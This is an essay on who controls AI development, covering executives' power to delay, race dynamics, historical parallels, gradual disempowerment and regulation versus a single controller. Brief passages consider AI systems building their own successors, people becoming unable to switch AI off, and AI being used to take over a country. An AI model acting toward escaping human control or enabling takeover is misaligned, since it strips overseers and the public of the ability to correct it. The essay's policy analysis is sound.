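"No one is in control" is an odd description, because a few dozen powerful people make the big decisions about AI, and they are easy to name. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic choose when to start a training run, and both companies delayed one in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg can hold back a Meta model. The executives and boards of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta approve the spending on most of the data centres, and American officials decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

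These people can also refuse to do things. In June 2024, Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. In autumn 2025, a senior official at the department, by then called the Department of War, decided the terms were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. Anthropic largely held to those two restrictions. The department then labelled Claude a supply chain risk, a step the government usually reserves for companies like Huawei, according to Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. The official and the company both made consequential choices, but the dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast anyone should develop it.

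One measure of someone's power over AI development as a whole is how much later the next advance would arrive if they stopped. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of the second and quits for good. The second developer reaches the same point two months later, so AI development is delayed by about two months. The delay might be a little longer if the second developer had been learning from the first, or shorter if it hired the first developer's staff. If the second developer quits instead, the most advanced AI may not be delayed at all. A chief executive with complete power over an enormous company may therefore be able to delay AI by only a few weeks or months.

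The US government could do much more, because one law could bind every American developer, though Chinese developers might still catch up. So it is misleading to say that nobody has any power over AI development as a whole.

The leading chief executives also have considerable power as a group. They can coordinate more easily than the 100 depositors in a bank run, since half a dozen people can talk in a single meeting. Distrust, antitrust law and disagreement about the danger hinder them. People created these obstacles and could change them, though no chief executive could do so alone.

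Critics have good reason to be suspicious when a powerful person calls AI unstoppable. An executive who says that someone else would build it anyway avoids having to explain why he is building it himself. Seymour Melman made the same complaint about talk of runaway weapons. Amodei mostly avoids this excuse. He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. But in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He can argue that a pause is undesirable, but whether it is feasible depends partly on what he and a few other people would agree to.

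The belief that a race is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. In the earlier stag hunt, being careful was the better choice only if a developer thought its rival was more than about 71% likely to be careful too. Suppose two developers both put that chance at 80%, so both are careful. After hearing speeches and reading articles about an unstoppable race, each lowers its estimate to 60%. Going fast is now the better choice for both, so the race happens and the articles seem to have been right, even though the technology, the danger and the developers' interests have not changed.

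Optimism can't always stop the race, because even an unworried developer will keep racing unless the rules or the rewards change. Blaming individuals has limits for the same reason. If Sam Altman resigned, his successor would face the same investors and competitors.

Many of the people who warn most strongly about losing control also say that it depends on choices. Anthony Aguirre, one of the gloomiest, predicts in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that people will lose control of AI and that a race to build it may well lead to a world war. But his prediction applies only to the present course, and the first way he gives for a race to end is that an agreement or outside force stops it. A later chapter, *Engineering the future*, describes what people could do if they chose to keep AI as a human tool. Some people may use the claim that no one is in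 control as an excuse, but Aguirre is urging people to take control.

### If nobody ever steered history

Nobody planned the spread of farming or the Industrial Revolution. Both changed how most people lived, and no government of the time could have stopped either. Most people alive today would not want to go back. If history has always worked like this, people have never controlled it and so can't lose control of it to AI.

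One answer to the argument that humanity has come through uncontrolled changes before is that the people who make it descend from the survivors. Many peoples of the Americas had no say in the European expansion that brought them smallpox and conquest, and some disappeared. The more common answer is that earlier changes were slow, reversible and dependent on human cooperation.

New technologies usually spread slowly, and institutions needed that time to adapt. Richard Arkwright set up his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and the British Parliament didn't pass a factory law with government inspectors to enforce it until 1833. Even with social media, Narayanan says, research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with the effects. But some workers faced faster change. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850.

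The contrast between AI and past technologies is weak for jobs, since organisations may adopt AI nearly as slowly as they adopted electricity. It is much stronger for dangers that need only one capable model.

People could not reverse many of the earlier changes either. Farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering could, so after enough generations a farming society couldn't go back without most of its members starving. Aguirre warns that people may one day be as unable to turn off the AI systems that run things as they now are to turn off oil companies, the internet or capitalism. His comparison also shows that people already live with things they can't switch off.

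The scale of a possible mistake is a more important difference than its permanence. When one ancient society collapsed, others usually carried on and could learn from it. A global catastrophe caused by AI would leave no society to do the same. Nuclear weapons created a danger of this size decades ago, but they don't spread by copying, and a government has to decide to use them.

The point about dependence on human cooperation is the strongest part of the reply. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, couldn't get clear orders about the huge crowd in front of him, so he opened the gate. The government had soldiers and a guarded border, but both depended on people like Jäger doing their jobs. Armies, factories and tax offices have always had the same weakness, which has given ordinary people some power to stop things they couldn't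 direct.

AI could remove that power by doing the work of guards, clerks and engineers, and this is the main fear behind gradual disempowerment. It hasn't happened yet. AI companies still need researchers who could resign and electricity workers who could strike. But each step towards automated research makes the companies less dependent on those researchers. Anthropic says that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of people losing control of them might increase.

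If Narayanan is right about crane operators, people will keep their bargaining power for a long time. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that he expects AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades, and says that "normal" would then be the wrong word. A slow change could remove people's ability to refuse just as completely as a fast one, though they would have more time to notice.

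### Markets, science and the danger of a single controller

London has no official in charge of bread, but its shops rarely run out. Friedrich Hayek's economics paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains how this can work. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without having to know why. No planner could collect everything these manufacturers know about their own needs. Science also works largely without a central plan, since researchers choose many of their own problems and check one another's results.

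Firm control can be far worse than no control. Mao Zedong's government took charge of Chinese agriculture in the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, and tens of millions of people starved. In 1948 the Soviet government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko against the country's geneticists, and Soviet biology took many years to recover. AI would therefore not necessarily be safer if someone were in charge of it.

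But markets and science serve people well only under certain conditions, and frontier AI doesn't fully meet them.

| What has to hold | An example where it holds | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Those who cause harm pay for it | An airline loses passengers and money after a crash | Customers can sue over a faulty product, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| People can trace harm to its cause | Investigators can usually explain a plane crash | Often possible for a break-in, much harder for gradual effects on society |
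| Failures are small enough to learn from | One bakery's mistake doesn't spoil another's bread | A flaw in a model affects every copy at once |
| The process needs the people it serves | A shop needs customers with money | True today, but less so if AI does most paid work |

These conditions seldom hold without some help. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including clothing factories, meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Other people suffered the consequences of accidents, so the companies had little reason to prevent them. This competition ended when regulation made the companies bear the cost of accidents. Similarly, nobody directs London's bread supply, but inspectors can close a bakery that poisons its customers. AI development can therefore serve people well without a director, but only if someone can change the rules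 or stop a dangerous project in time.

Giving anyone that power creates another danger. If five developers each have an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 14%. A government could put all the work in one careful organisation and perhaps reduce the chance of an accident to 1%, but the organisation's leaders might use their AI to take over the country. On these figures, one organisation is safer only if the chance of such a takeover is below about 13%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who distrust governments will estimate them very differently from people who distrust companies.

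Narayanan and Kapoor think this conflict is unavoidable. Governments can monitor the most powerful AI more easily if a few closely watched organisations hold it, but many businesses then depend on the same models and share their weaknesses. Giving everyone access helps more people defend themselves, but nobody can take a dangerous model back. They prefer to spread AI widely, though they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Aguirre is much more worried about superintelligence, but he doesn't trust a single controller either. He argues that no existing institution could develop such a system without giving other powers a reason to attack it.

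However, stopping a project takes much less power than running one. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs without putting anyone in charge of the chemical industry. A common limit on the pace of AI could likewise leave several developers competing. The limit would still require inspectors, who would learn valuable secrets but wouldn't need to run the models.

The May 2026 essay offers a useful way to judge such limits. Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Amodei's proposed waiting period between generations of models would clearly act before harm has occurred, but it would apply to the companies whose research creates the danger, and Congress would have to pass it. A ban on publishing model weights would be more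 extraordinary, because it would also restrict many researchers and small companies that have harmed no one.

A government could abuse even a power that only let it stop AI development. Officials who could halt any training run could threaten to use that power against a company that refused an unrelated demand. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic, after the company refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, shows that this concern is realistic. A law granting the power would therefore also need to specify what evidence officials must produce and let a court overrule them quickly.
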